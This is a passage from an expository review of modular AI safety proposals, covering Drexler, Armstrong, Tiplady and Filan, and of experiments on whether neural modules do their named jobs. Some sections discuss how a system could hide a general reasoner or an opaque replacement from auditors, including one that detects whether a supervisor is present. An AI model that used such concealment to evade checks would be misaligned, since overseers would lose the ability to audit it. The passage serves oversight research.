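Armstrong's general reasoner disguised as a language module would pass every language test, and might outscore a real parser. Drexler's main remedy is to keep the program short, which is meant to exclude such a reasoner, but a general learner can be shorter than a specialist. Suppose a complete set of rules for English takes 40 megabytes, while a general learner takes 5 megabytes and needs 10 megabytes of text to learn English. Choosing the shortest program would then select the general learner, at 15 megabytes. These figures are invented, but Drexler's plan itself depends on general learners being compact and specific facts making up most of the bulk of knowledge.

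His plan partly answers this. A second round of shrinking, judged only on the specialist's own tasks, can produce a module that no longer learns. Starting every task from the same saved state also prevents lasting changes. Such a module could still reason in unexpected ways within a task, but it could not build up knowledge over months.

Drexler acknowledges a different weakness in knowledge metering, which is that a capable system can infer facts nobody taught it. For example, someone who asks a specialist system to design an aircraft must describe the air it will fly through, which reveals something about the planet. He thinks engineers can sometimes set clear limits on such inferences, but that with informal knowledge about the world their extent may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". A record of inputs therefore works best for arbitrary facts, such as vocabulary, and much less well for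 facts the module can infer from what it already knows.

The method also relies on an honest AI to do the shrinking. Drexler assumes that systems gain the ability to improve themselves before they become dangerous agents, or that researchers can return to an earlier saved version and make the changes happen in that order. Under that assumption, the AI has no plan to hide. He adds that even in an adversarial case, a distiller could replace a needlessly complex structure with a new, compact one without understanding the original. That seems right if the distiller is trustworthy, but if the distiller is the system with something to hide, engineers would have no reason to trust the replacement.

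### Whether the judgement survives joining

Armstrong worries about modules that work only with one another, as in the parcel sorter, where a chooser trained on "Street" failed on "St". The noise and bugs he proposes are a sensible precaution. If engineers had trained the chooser on addresses with random abbreviations and spelling errors, it would probably have worked with the new reader. However, noise prepares a module only for the kinds of variation that someone thought to include. It also conflicts with the aim of keeping modules narrow, because a module that works with any neighbour is more general.

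Joining modules can also create abilities that no module has alone. Drexler acknowledges that people could combine safe components into risky systems, and that his techniques "cannot ensure safety" by themselves. His main example is a system for engineering design. A chatbot discusses requirements with the user, and a second module turns them into a formal, physical specification. Design generators propose candidates, and evaluators score them using a physics simulator. A curator saves the good designs in a catalogue that the generators can draw on later.

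Each part has a limited job, and the chatbot does none of the engineering. The catalogue lets the whole system learn over time even if every specialist restarts from the same state, but what it learns is a set of designs that people can inspect. Engineers can find this knowledge more easily than if it accumulated in a network's parameters.

Together, though, the generators and evaluators form a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. Drexler notes that such searches form a continuum, with circuit design at one end and strategic planning at the other. A generator that proposes circuits and an evaluator that scores them could each pass its own test, but if someone widened the specifications to include companies, the same arrangement would search for business strategies. The fixed interface is the main safeguard against this, so engineers need to test what can pass through it as well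 as the modules on either side.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic about errors that survive the checks. In the discussion under his 2020 post *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, he suggested that once engineers have a satisfactory model of what a module does, they can retrain the module to fit it more closely. If they retrain the modules independently, the remaining errors should be uncorrelated and should worsen the system's performance without causing a catastrophe. A critic replied that engineers might as well replace the module with their model if it runs fast enough, but doubted that an accurate model would exist. The self-driving example, where a better distance model made the detectors worse, also casts doubt on Filan's hope. Modules that engineers retrain separately may have independent errors when tested alone but still perform badly when exposed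 to one another's errors in use.

### How much a joining network could hide

Even if the standard components are safe, a trained network still has to connect them. Tiplady worried that this network might learn its own opaque substitute for a well-understood component, such as one for vision, and that the system would rely on the substitute instead.

Tiplady proposed counting parameters to check whether the joining network could hide a replacement for a module. Suppose the best known vision component has $N$ parameters. If the joining network has $N$ or fewer, it could hide a full replacement only by doing the vision component's job with fewer parameters, while also doing its own job. He compared this to someone suddenly claiming a tenfold improvement in processor speed. If the joining network has $100N$ parameters and engineers can explain all but a tenth of them, the unexplained $10N$ are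 enough for ten replacements.

| Size of joining network | Share unexplained | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | all of it | $N$ |
| $10N$ | 10% | $N$ |
| $100N$ | 10% | $10N$ |
| $100N$ | 1% | $N$ |

Tiplady described the cases between these as uncertain. The large cases in the table are demanding. With a joining network of $100N$, engineers would need to explain more than 99% of it before the unexplained part became smaller than one vision component.

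The argument works only if the best known component is close to the smallest possible one. Let $r$ be the size of the joining network divided by $N$, let $u$ be the share that engineers cannot explain, and suppose a replacement could be $c$ times smaller than the known component. Counting parameters rules out a hidden replacement only if

$$u \times r < \frac{1}{c}$$

If the joining network is the same size as the component ($r = 1$) and $c = 1$, explaining any part of the joining network is enough. If $c = 10$ instead, engineers must explain more than 90% of it.

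Tiplady expects $c$ to stay near 1 because companies would spend heavily on improving the components, which makes a training run unlikely to produce something far better by accident. This is plausible for a replacement that does the whole job equally well. But companies usually care more about accuracy and speed than about having the fewest parameters. A harmful replacement could also be much cruder than the original. One that only had to recognise whether a supervisor was in the room might need a tiny fraction of $N$.

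The number of parameters is also an imperfect measure of capacity. If the chip stores each parameter in 4 bits and the joining network uses 16, the joining network has four times as much storage for the same number of parameters. The count is also useful only with a known component to compare it to, and there is no standard module for deception that would provide a value of $N$.

Tiplady considered the requirement for a thin joining network the weakest part of his case. Developers can meet it today in one sense, because they often adapt a large general-purpose model with only a LoRA branch. But the large model is then a component far too broad to have a stated function. Moving abilities from the joining network into a component makes the network easier to check but the component harder to check.

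### Building upward from understood parts, or dividing a finished network

Filan wanted developers to be able to tell, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. He hoped they could do this by understanding how the system worked. He thought it might be hard to design capable and transparent models by hand, so he favored making trained networks easier to understand by adding a preference for transparency to the training procedure. A later section covers attempts to train networks that divide more cleanly into modules.

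Much of the disagreement under his post was about laptops. The critic pointed out that a trained computer scientist doesn't understand a laptop down to its mechanism, even though people designed it to be understandable. Another commenter replied that laptops "did not fall out of the sky one day". Engineers built them over years from components that somebody understood, the commenter argued, and could perhaps do the same with neural networks.

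The critic then realised that they had been discussing different plans. In the first plan, developers build a few small modules, understand them, use them to build larger modules, and repeat. The critic agreed that this would give developers the kind of understanding that laptop makers have, but thought that developing modules one at a time would make the system uncompetitive. In the second, developers train a network end to end, with some pressure towards modularity, and then have to work out what they have made, more like people who find a laptop that fell out of the sky.

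The critic roughly estimated the cost of trying to understand a finished network. Training an image classifier cost about $50, and researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one. At $250,000 per person-year, that effort cost $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much as the training. The critic suggested reducing the ratio by perhaps a factor of ten to allow for the cost of collecting data, and accepted that later efforts would be cheaper. AI tools could reduce the ratio further, but Filan would not accept an analysis by a machine-learning system unless someone had made that system transparent and verified it.

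How this ratio changes with size matters more. Filan estimated, with reservations, that training cost rises as the number of parameters to the power 1.6, based on published trends in language-model training. A network 100 times larger would then cost about 1,600 times as much to train. If it divides neatly into modules that each cost the same to understand, the cost of understanding rises only 100-fold, and the ratio falls from 50,000 to roughly 3,200. If the cost of understanding rises with the square of the size, it grows 10,000-fold and the ratio climbs to about 315,000. The critic expected the cost of understanding to grow faster than linearly, because people would struggle to recognise the modules even where they existed.

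One reason to expect this is that modules interact, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 for ten modules to 499,500 for a thousand. Another commenter quoted Wei Dai's guess that a network trained only for capability would be "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", with too many modules and interactions for any team to follow. Filan thought training could steer networks towards simpler structures, partly because few people had tried to do so. He also believed that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, though he admitted that his academic background might bias him.

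Researchers who try to divide a trained network into modules have one advantage that Wei Dai's account leaves out. Modules that exchange information need a consistent code, so researchers who decode it once may be able to read every message that uses it. But they have to find the modules first, and a code that arose in training may not match any human concept.

Building upward therefore makes a system easier to audit but slower to develop. As a compromise, the critic suggested that developers could train a moderately capable system end to end, work out what its modules do, and use those modules when training a more capable one. They would still have to divide a finished network, but a smaller and easier one. Tiplady's count shows that the difficulty returns in the more capable system. If the understood modules have 10 billion parameters in total and the next system has 100 billion, the 90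 billion new parameters could hold nine copies of everything the developers have understood. To keep the new part small, they would have to add abilities as further checked modules, which is the slow process the compromise was meant to avoid.

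## Neural module networks: does each module do the job it is named for?

The safety proposals assume that engineers can give part of a system a job and then check that it does that job. Neural module networks are a way to test this assumption, because they answer questions by combining small networks with names such as "find" and "count". Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced them in the mid-2010s to answer questions about pictures. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues measured how faithful the modules were by comparing their outputs with what a person would expect from their names. The most accurate of their modular networks for pictures had the least faithful modules.

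### From a question to a program

A neural module network has a parser, which turns a question into a short program, and a set of modules, which carry out the program's steps. For example, "What is the object on the refrigerator?", a question from the survey *Visual question answering* (2025), requires one step to find the refrigerator and another to identify the object on it. The same "find" module can be used for many questions, so in principle the network can answer a new question by combining familiar steps. The program also appears to explain how the network reached its answer.

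Subramanian and colleagues use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which the network must judge true or false. The program is:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

If there are two dogs, one black and one brown, the steps should produce these outputs:

| Step | Expected output |
|---|---|
| find[dogs] | both dogs |
| filter[black] | the black dog |
| count, applied to the dogs | 2 |
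| count, applied to the black dogs | 1 |
| equal | false |

An object detector first draws 36 boxes around things in the picture, and "find" and "filter" then output a probability for each box. "Find" should give both dogs a high probability, and "filter" should then lower the brown dog's.

Training usually scores only the final answer, so any set of module outputs that leads to "false" gets the same score. In this example, a network trained this way gave the right answer even though "find" failed to locate one of the dogs properly. "Find" had taken over part of the job of "filter".

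### How one module absorbs another's job

This can happen with the "count" module, which in one version receives the picture's visual features as well as the probabilities from the earlier modules. It can then learn to pick out the right objects itself, in which case training does little to correct "find" and "filter". In one case, "find" gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but "count" still arrived at the correct number, three.

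A simpler version adds up the probabilities. It has no parameters, so training can improve the count only by improving the modules before it. But it counts a dog twice if two boxes overlap on it, and twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add one dog to the count even if there is no dog in the picture. Subramanian and colleagues also tried a compromise with fewer than 300 parameters, which learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes but doesn't receive the picture's visual features.

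A module can also take over another module's job because of how words are represented. Modern language models represent each word in light of the words around it, so "car" in "red car" may already carry the colour. "Find[car]" can then learn to find only red cars, which leaves "filter[red]" with nothing to do. In one test "find[llamas]" selected no llamas, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and none of the llamas were eating. *Neuro-Symbolic VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, 2021), a review of such systems, gives the similar example of a module for "left" that learns to select things that are both to the left and red, so its output would leak information about colour.

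### Checking the modules against hand-marked outputs

Subramanian and colleagues call a network module-wise faithful if each module has learned its intended operation, which they judge by whether the module's outputs are correct. They tested a visual network on NLVR2, a dataset of sentences that are true or false of a pair of images, and a text network on DROP, a dataset of questions that require steps such as comparing or adding numbers in a passage. To provide correct module outputs for comparison, experts drew the boxes each module should select in 536 NLVR2 examples, and annotators marked the phrases each module should pick out for 215 DROP questions.

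A wrong program could make a good module look bad, so the researchers supplied reference programs when they measured faithfulness. The visual network had no parser. Its programs were converted automatically from step-by-step breakdowns that crowd workers had written, and a few were needlessly complicated. A complete system would also make parsing errors, so the results, if anything, overstate how well the approach works.

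For the visual network, precision is the share of a module's selected boxes that match a hand-drawn box, and recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. Two boxes match if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. The object detector's boxes limited the best possible average F1 to 0.89.

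The researchers tried three remedies. They restricted the "count" module, hid the surrounding words from each module, and pre-trained "find" and "filter" on pictures with labelled boxes.

| Visual network | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, "find" | F1, "relocate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Count" sees the visual features | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| "Count" adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
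| Compromise "count" | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Compromise, surrounding words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Compromise, pre-training | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Compromise, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.21 |

A model not divided into modules scored 71.7%. An auditor who saw only the module names and the accuracy figures would have chosen the network in the top row, whose modules were the least faithful.

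With all three remedies, faithfulness rose from 0.11 to 0.47 and accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. That is a good trade for an auditor, but 0.47 is about half of the maximum possible score of 0.89. "Relocate", which moves from one object to a related one, such as from a dog to its tongue, became less faithful. The pre-training did not cover it, and its targets are often small and hard to enclose in a bounding box.

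The average also hides large differences between objects. "Find" scored 0.71 on dogs, which are common in the dataset, and 0.05 on safety pins. An engineer might reasonably mark the module complete for dogs, but the name "find" isn't limited to dogs. Some of the scores are low because the test counts a slightly misplaced box as an error. When the researchers penalised only boxes that missed the correct objects entirely, the top network scored 0.25 and the bottom one 0.62.

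### The text network

In the text network, modules spread probability over the words of the passage. If the correct output consists of $N$ phrases $s_1, \ldots, s_N$, and $p_j$ is the probability on word $j$, the module's error is

$$I = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \left( \sum_{j \in s_i} p_j \right)$$

A lower error is better. When two phrases are correct, a perfect module puts 0.5 on each and has an error of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while a module that puts 0.4 on each has an error of 1.83. The figures are useful for comparing networks on the same questions, but a perfect module's error isn't always zero.

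| Text network | Answer score (F1, out of 100) | Module error |
|---|---|---|
| No programs in training, with a shortcut module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No programs in training, no shortcut module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Some programs in training | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Some programs, no sorting or comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Some programs, supervised module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The shortcut module, "extract-answer", reads the answer directly from the passage. It raises the answer score because it handles questions that the other modules can't express, but those modules get no training whenever the parser chooses "extract-answer". Supervising module outputs reduced the error from 11.2 to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers.

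Leaving out a module can also force another module to do its job. Without a module that picks the largest number, "find[touchdown]" has to find the longest touchdown instead of all of them. Subramanian and colleagues call the resulting error of 8.4 a deterioration, which makes sense only in comparison with the supervised network's 6.5.

### What faithful modules cost

Supervision requires someone to specify what each module should output. For "find" and "filter", the researchers could take labels from another dataset, which contained questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and boxes that people had already drawn. In the text network, simple rules produced the labels for modules that find numbers and dates. "Relocate" had no such source of labels, and a new module for a specialised field probably wouldn't have one either.

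Restricting what a module can compute needs no extra labels, but it limits what the module can learn. Berlot-Attwell describes a heavily restricted system, the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, in which most operations are fixed code. Those operations can't drift from their stated jobs, but the system can't learn new kinds of operations, so a programmer has to add them.

Developers would accept these drawbacks more readily if faithful modules also handled new kinds of questions better. They did in a test on text, where the researchers trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the module outputs raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3. In three similar tests on pictures, however, the least faithful network tended to do best. So an auditor can't assume that competition will push developers towards faithful modules.

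### From ready-made modules to image tools

These were small networks by current standards, and few researchers now train a set of modules from scratch in this way. *Visual Programming* (2022) instead connected ready-made modules through a program and displayed the input and output of every step, so users could see where an answer went wrong. Because such modules learn their jobs beforehand, training on final answers can't merge those jobs.

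One module may still be broad enough to answer most questions without the others. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) studied ViperGPT, in which a language model writes a Python program that calls several vision models. One of these, BLIP-2, can answer questions about pictures by itself. On questions with free-form answers, ViperGPT kept 95% of its performance with BLIP-2 as its only module, and 84% with BLIP-2 removed. The other modules can evidently do much of what BLIP-2 does, so the drop in performance when it is removed understates how much ViperGPT normally relies on it.

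The 84% figure depends heavily on the scoring method, which had a language model judge whether each answer was acceptable. Under the benchmarks' own scoring, which compares each answer's wording with reference answers, ViperGPT kept only about half of its performance without BLIP-2.

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) includes cases in which further training on top of ready-made modules corrected both a wrong intermediate output and the final answer. A few examples can't show how often this happens, and most work on module networks before 2020 had the same weakness.

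Many recent systems use a single vision-language model that calls tools, most often one that crops and enlarges part of a picture. The crop tool does what its name says, but the model may crop an irrelevant region or fail to use the result. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that work with images and code, warns that a correctly formatted tool call may supply no evidence relevant to the answer.

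Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, examined two such systems on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. They asked GPT-4o whether any of a system's crops contained an object the question asked about. At least one crop did for only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

Their remedy is a modern way to supervise intermediate outputs. During training, another model rewards crops that contain useful evidence, so people don't have to draw boxes. The resulting system, CodeV, gave a correct answer backed by a relevant crop on 68.0% of all V\* questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes, though overall accuracy was 84.8% for both. The test measures almost the same thing as the reward, so some improvement is unsurprising. A more informative result is that replacing the crops with random ones changed CodeV's next action in 44.5% of cases,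 compared with 0.5% for DeepEyes. Even so, only 8.9% of CodeV's final answers changed.

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how each crop changed the model's probability for the correct answer minus its probability for the most probable wrong one. For DeepEyes, this lead grew by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after an irrelevant crop from elsewhere in the picture. The content of the crop therefore accounted for only 0.053 of the 0.412 gain.

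Across four models, between 35% and 73% of V\* runs either called the tool when the model was already nearly certain or received no crop that measurably helped. The crops can still matter. When the researchers replaced every crop with an irrelevant one, DeepEyes stayed at about 83%, but Mini-o3 fell from 87.8% to 23.6%. Part of that fall occurred because Mini-o3 often detected the mismatch and kept requesting crops until it reached its limit.

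A model can also come to rely on crops it doesn't need. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, trained one copy of a model with real crops and another with a line of text in place of every returned image. Across six benchmarks, the copy that never saw a crop averaged 71.2%, and the other averaged 69.8%. They conclude that, on current benchmarks, the useful part of a tool call is its text, which specifies where to look and what to look for. But the original model averaged 73.9% on the same benchmarks when it answered directly without tools, so these questions may not need the tool.

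A module can also do its job correctly without influencing the answer. *Pursuing Minimal Sufficiency in Spatial Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which one model extracts spatial information from a scene and another reasons about it. In one failure, the perception model correctly placed an object to the south, but the reasoning model redid the geometry, made a mistake and chose the wrong answer. Testing the perception model alone would not have revealed that mistake. To learn what a module contributes, an auditor has to compare its output with its stated job, then alter that output and see whether the final answer changes.

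## Experiments on whether separate modules learn separate jobs

When researchers checked "find" and "filter" against hand-drawn boxes, they assumed that a good network would divide the work as the modules' names suggest. Nobody knows whether that is the best way to divide up questions about pictures. Artificial data removes this doubt because researchers write the rules that generate the answers, so they know what each part should learn. Three studies using artificial data found that ordinary training does not reliably put each job in one part of the network.

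### When training has to assign the jobs

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 small models on data generated by 2 to 32 rules. In the simplest version, each example consists of two random numbers and a label naming the rule that applies to them. Rule $c$ gives the answer

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

Suppose rule 1 is $2x_1 + x_2$ and rule 2 is $x_1 - 3x_2$. The inputs $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ then give 4 under rule 1 and −5 under rule 2. Other versions used sequences, with a new choice of rule at each step. The modular systems always had as many modules as rules, so the ideal division was one rule per module.

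A modular system's answer is a weighted sum of its modules' answers, $\hat{y} = \sum_m p_m \hat{y}_m$, where $p_m$ is the share given to module $m$. The systems differed in how they set these shares. All had roughly the same number of parameters, and the one with the lowest error counted as the best.

| System | How it sets the shares | Experiments won |
|---|---|---|
| One network | It has no modules | 10.8% |
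| Modules trained end to end | Each module computes its own confidence from the numbers and the label | 7.3% |
| Modules told what to route on | Training sets the shares, using only the label | 20.5% |
| Modules given the true assignment | Each label switches on its own module | 61.4% |

With enough capacity, modules trained end to end can represent everything that modules given the true assignment can. Their poor results therefore come mainly from training, which fails to find a good division of jobs even though one exists.

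In a direct comparison, modules trained end to end beat the single network in 59.6% of experiments. When all the systems were compared, though, these modules came first less often than the single network, presumably because the better-informed systems usually beat them wherever modules helped. These figures don't show the size of the wins, but Mittal and colleagues describe the advantage over the single network as often small. With only a few rules, the single network often did as well or better. True specialisation helped most when there were many rules, and it also made training faster.

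Modules can fail to divide the work in two ways. In collapse, some modules sit idle while others handle several rules. With $R$ equally common rules, and $p(m)$ as module $m$'s average share of the work, the two measures of collapse are

$$C_A = \frac{R}{R-1} \sum_{m=1}^{R} \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{R} - p(m)\right), \qquad C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

The first adds up how far the underused modules fall short of an equal share. The second looks only at the least-used module.

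Modules can also fail to specialise even though all of them are busy, because each contributes to every rule. One measure of this is based on mutual information, which here means how much the choice of module reveals about the rule $r$:

$$S = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}\right]$$

A second measure gives the distance from the nearest one-to-one assignment of modules to rules. A third tests whether the modules' shares follow the rules' frequencies when those frequencies change. Lower scores are better on every measure. With four rules, the formulas give these scores for three possible outcomes:

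| Outcome | $C_A$ | $C_W$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each module handles one rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One module is idle and another handles two rules | 0.33 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Modules trained end to end specialised better than modules with random shares, but much less well than those given the true assignment. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, which is when specialisation would have been most useful. Routing on the label alone reduced collapse but improved specialisation only slightly. This is surprising because the label completely identifies the rule, so training only had to match labels to modules.

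An engineer can detect collapse by recording how often each module runs. Poor specialisation is harder to detect, because measuring it requires a list of the true rules, and nobody has such a list for ordinary text or pictures. Mittal and colleagues suggest several remedies, including training the system to spread work evenly across its modules. This should reduce collapse, but the last row of the table shows that work can be spread perfectly evenly without any specialisation.

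Their systems were also unusual in that they trained with generic, untuned settings on unlimited noise-free data and blended the modules' answers instead of choosing one module at a time. Better settings or a stricter choice of module might narrow the gap.

### How little two modules can exchange before they specialise

In those experiments, the systems learned during training which module to use. Béna and Goodman instead fixed this in advance by showing each of two modules a different handwritten digit, and they varied the number of connections between the modules.

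The network had to report one digit if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit if they differed. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit, saying whether that digit was odd or even. Each module had 25 neurons, which allowed up to 625 connections in each direction. If a fraction $p$ of these exist, the usual measure of structural modularity is

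$$Q = \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

| Connections in each direction | $p$ | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 625 | 1 | 0 |
| 69 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 0.498 |

Networks with a modularity score $Q$ above 0.4 count as very modular, but the networks in this experiment specialised only weakly at that level. Specialisation rose sharply only as $Q$ approached its maximum of 0.5. Even with 89% of the possible connections missing, the modules did not divide the work cleanly. Removing connections also made the network less accurate, so developers would have a reason to keep too many for the modules to specialise.

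Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, each with the trained network frozen.

- **Probing:** they trained a separate small network to identify each digit from one module's activity. A specialised module reveals its own digit and not the other.
- **Ablation:** they trained one readout on both modules, then masked a module and recorded how much accuracy fell for each digit.
- **Correlation:** they kept one digit the same, changed the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

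They rescaled each score so that 0 meant no link between module and digit and 1 meant a perfect link. They then subtracted a module's score for one digit from its score for the other, and combined the two modules' differences:

$$F^m = \bar{M}(m,0) - \bar{M}(m,1), \qquad F = \frac{|F^0 - F^1|}{2}$$

Suppose a probe identifies a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 64% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1, the scores are 0.9 and 0.6, and the difference is 0.3. If the other module has the same scores for its own digit and the other digit, the network's specialisation is also 0.3. If the probe identified both digits perfectly from each module, specialisation would be 0.

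A low score on this scale can therefore mean that both modules contain a lot of information. Two things an auditor would take "complete" to mean are then false, because each module contains something besides its stated job and its knowledge also exists elsewhere. One bit would have been enough for the task, but nothing in the training discouraged the modules from sending more.

The three measures followed similar trends. The 2025 publication used ablation, while the study's 2021 version used a weight mask (described below). Both found specialisation only at extreme levels of separation, so the result depends less on one way of measuring, although the same researchers did both studies.

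Béna and Goodman also found that modules specialised more when they had few neurons or few connections to each other, when each saw only its own input, and when their outputs passed through a narrow channel. They specialised less when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then helped to predict the other. If both modules saw both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialised at about the point where one became too small to recognise both digits.

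Specialisation fell when each module had its own output and the more confident module decided. Often one module made most of the decisions while the other supplied context. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this is arguably also a division of labour, but their measures do not detect it because the deciding module needs information about both digits.

Specialisation also changed over the several steps the networks took to process each pair of digits. When the modules had many connections, specialisation fell as soon as they began to communicate. With noisy pictures it kept falling, because each step brought new information worth sharing. When one digit appeared before the other, the module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the visible one. An auditor who tested a module at only one step could therefore be wrong about what information it holds at the next.

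### One job learned twice

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for modules in ordinary networks that nobody had divided into modules. They defined a module as the set of weights (connection parameters) that a network needs for a particular function, and used masks to find these weights.

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
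2. Give each weight a probability of staying in the network, starting at 90%.
3. Run the network on one part of the task, keeping or removing each weight at random according to its probability.
4. Adjust the probabilities to keep the error low while removing as many weights as possible.
5. At the end, keep only the weights whose probability is above 50%.

Step 4 minimises

$$\text{task error} + \alpha \sum_i l_i$$

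where a higher $l_i$ means a higher probability of keeping weight $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the procedure favours removing weights. The final mask can keep or delete a weight but cannot rescale it, which limits how far it can change what the network does. Inverting the mask deletes the module and keeps everything else.

A network with well-organised modules should use different weights for different functions and reuse weights when it repeats a function. Csordás and colleagues tested these properties separately.

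In the first test, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input selected the operation. The operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between, which suggests some specialisation. With only the addition weights in place, a feedforward network (one that passes signals only from input to output) tended to add the numbers even when the input selected multiplication. An LSTM, a network with a memory, tended to produce invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

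Counting shared weights is a poor guide to specialisation on its own. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if it had used every addition weight, the overlap would have been only 26% of all the weights used. Csordás and colleagues therefore relied mainly on how much accuracy the network lost when they removed a module.

In the second test, researchers trained networks to calculate two sums, $a + b$ and $c + d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A network could use the same addition weights for both sums. Every network got both sums right essentially every time, whereas guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The researchers then deleted the weights needed for $a + b$ and tested both sums again.

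| Network | Accuracy on $a + b$ | Accuracy on $c + d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, both sums at once | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM, one sum at a time | 4% | 96% |

The networks had learned addition twice, so an auditor who found the weights for $a + b$, labelled them "addition" and deleted them would leave the other copy working. How many weights two tasks shared seemed to depend more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on whether they computed the same function.

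Similar duplication occurred when a network learned to recognise digits with their pixels scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, so the tasks could have shared all the later layers, but they shared less than 20% while the network had free space. Csordás and colleagues could force more sharing in later layers by starting each new mask strongly biased towards weights already in use, but this requires knowing in advance that two tasks should share a function.

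They suggest that reuse is difficult because the same weights have to transform information and carry it to the right place. To use one adder for both sums, the network must bring $c$ and $d$ to it in the same form as $a$ and $b$, then send their sum to a different output, so learning a second adder may be easier.

Duplication can also make a network appear to have learned a general rule when it has not. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, with every kind of combination included in the training data. They then trained masks on a subset of the data in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Accuracy fell sharply on the missing combinations, although the remaining weights should still have handled "jump twice" if the network applied one rule for "twice" to every action. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the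 output layer's weights for "jump". The network had evidently stored weights for particular combinations, which its original test score did not reveal.

Training a mask might create a module instead of finding one, since other researchers had shown that masks alone can make a network of random weights perform a task reasonably well. To test this, Csordás and colleagues masked about half of a network's layers and left the rest intact. If the mask had changed the computation, the two halves should no longer have worked together. Most networks lost little accuracy. The exception was a large feedforward network with its early layers masked on the double-addition task, but a smaller version behaved like the others. The researchers also trained pairs of masks for the same function in an image classifier and found an average overlap of 93%, so the method is fairly repeatable.

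### What small networks can show about large ones

A toy experiment is enough to show that separate wiring doesn't guarantee separate jobs. The modules didn't learn separate jobs even in a task designed to need only one bit of communication. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, a mathematical study of simple linear modules, makes the related point that a modular design can guarantee that modules combine, but not that they specialise.

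The experiments cannot show how specialised a large language model is. Béna and Goodman admit that a very simple task may prevent specialisation, because a small module can often do both jobs. Language models learn a much wider range of tasks. Han, Andreas and colleagues found partial specialisation in large language models that had no separate modules, so their finding does not contradict the toy results. Together, the results suggest that a network's wiring is a poor guide to how it divides jobs, since separate modules may share jobs and an undivided network may partly separate them.

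Scale could also increase or reduce duplication. In the scrambled-digit experiment, tasks began to share weights once the network ran out of space. Béna and Goodman's modules also stopped learning each other's digits when neurons or connections were scarce. A large model has far more space but also far more to learn, so an auditor cannot predict from its size alone whether it will contain duplicates.

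One argument that networks will duplicate operations applies whatever their size. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, processes its input through a series of layers. Csordás and colleagues point out that it can use the same weights for both products in $a \times b + c \times d$, because it can calculate them side by side in one layer. In $a \times b \times c$, the second multiplication needs the result of the first, so it has to happen in a later layer, which normally has its own weights. A language model that writes out its working could avoid this duplication by running the same layers again for the next step. But if it answers immediately, an auditor who finds a multiplier in one layer should look for another in a later layer.

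## Concept bottleneck models: information that passes a labelled interface

In the experiments on artificial data, nobody specified what one module should send to another, and the modules sent more than they needed to. In a concept bottleneck model, designers specify this as a list of named concepts. One module scores the input on each concept, and a second module predicts the answer from those scores alone. An engineer can tell what the second module bases its answers on if the scores carry only the named concepts, but in practice they often carry much more information.

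### Two modules and three ways to train them

A model for detecting skin cancer might first estimate whether a photograph shows dots or streaks on the skin, then use those estimates to predict melanoma. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026), a set of artificial test problems for such models, gives this example. A doctor can check whether the photograph shows streaks and correct the estimate if it doesn't. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

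Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, describe three ways to train the two modules.

| Training | First module learns from | Second module learns from |
|---|---|---|
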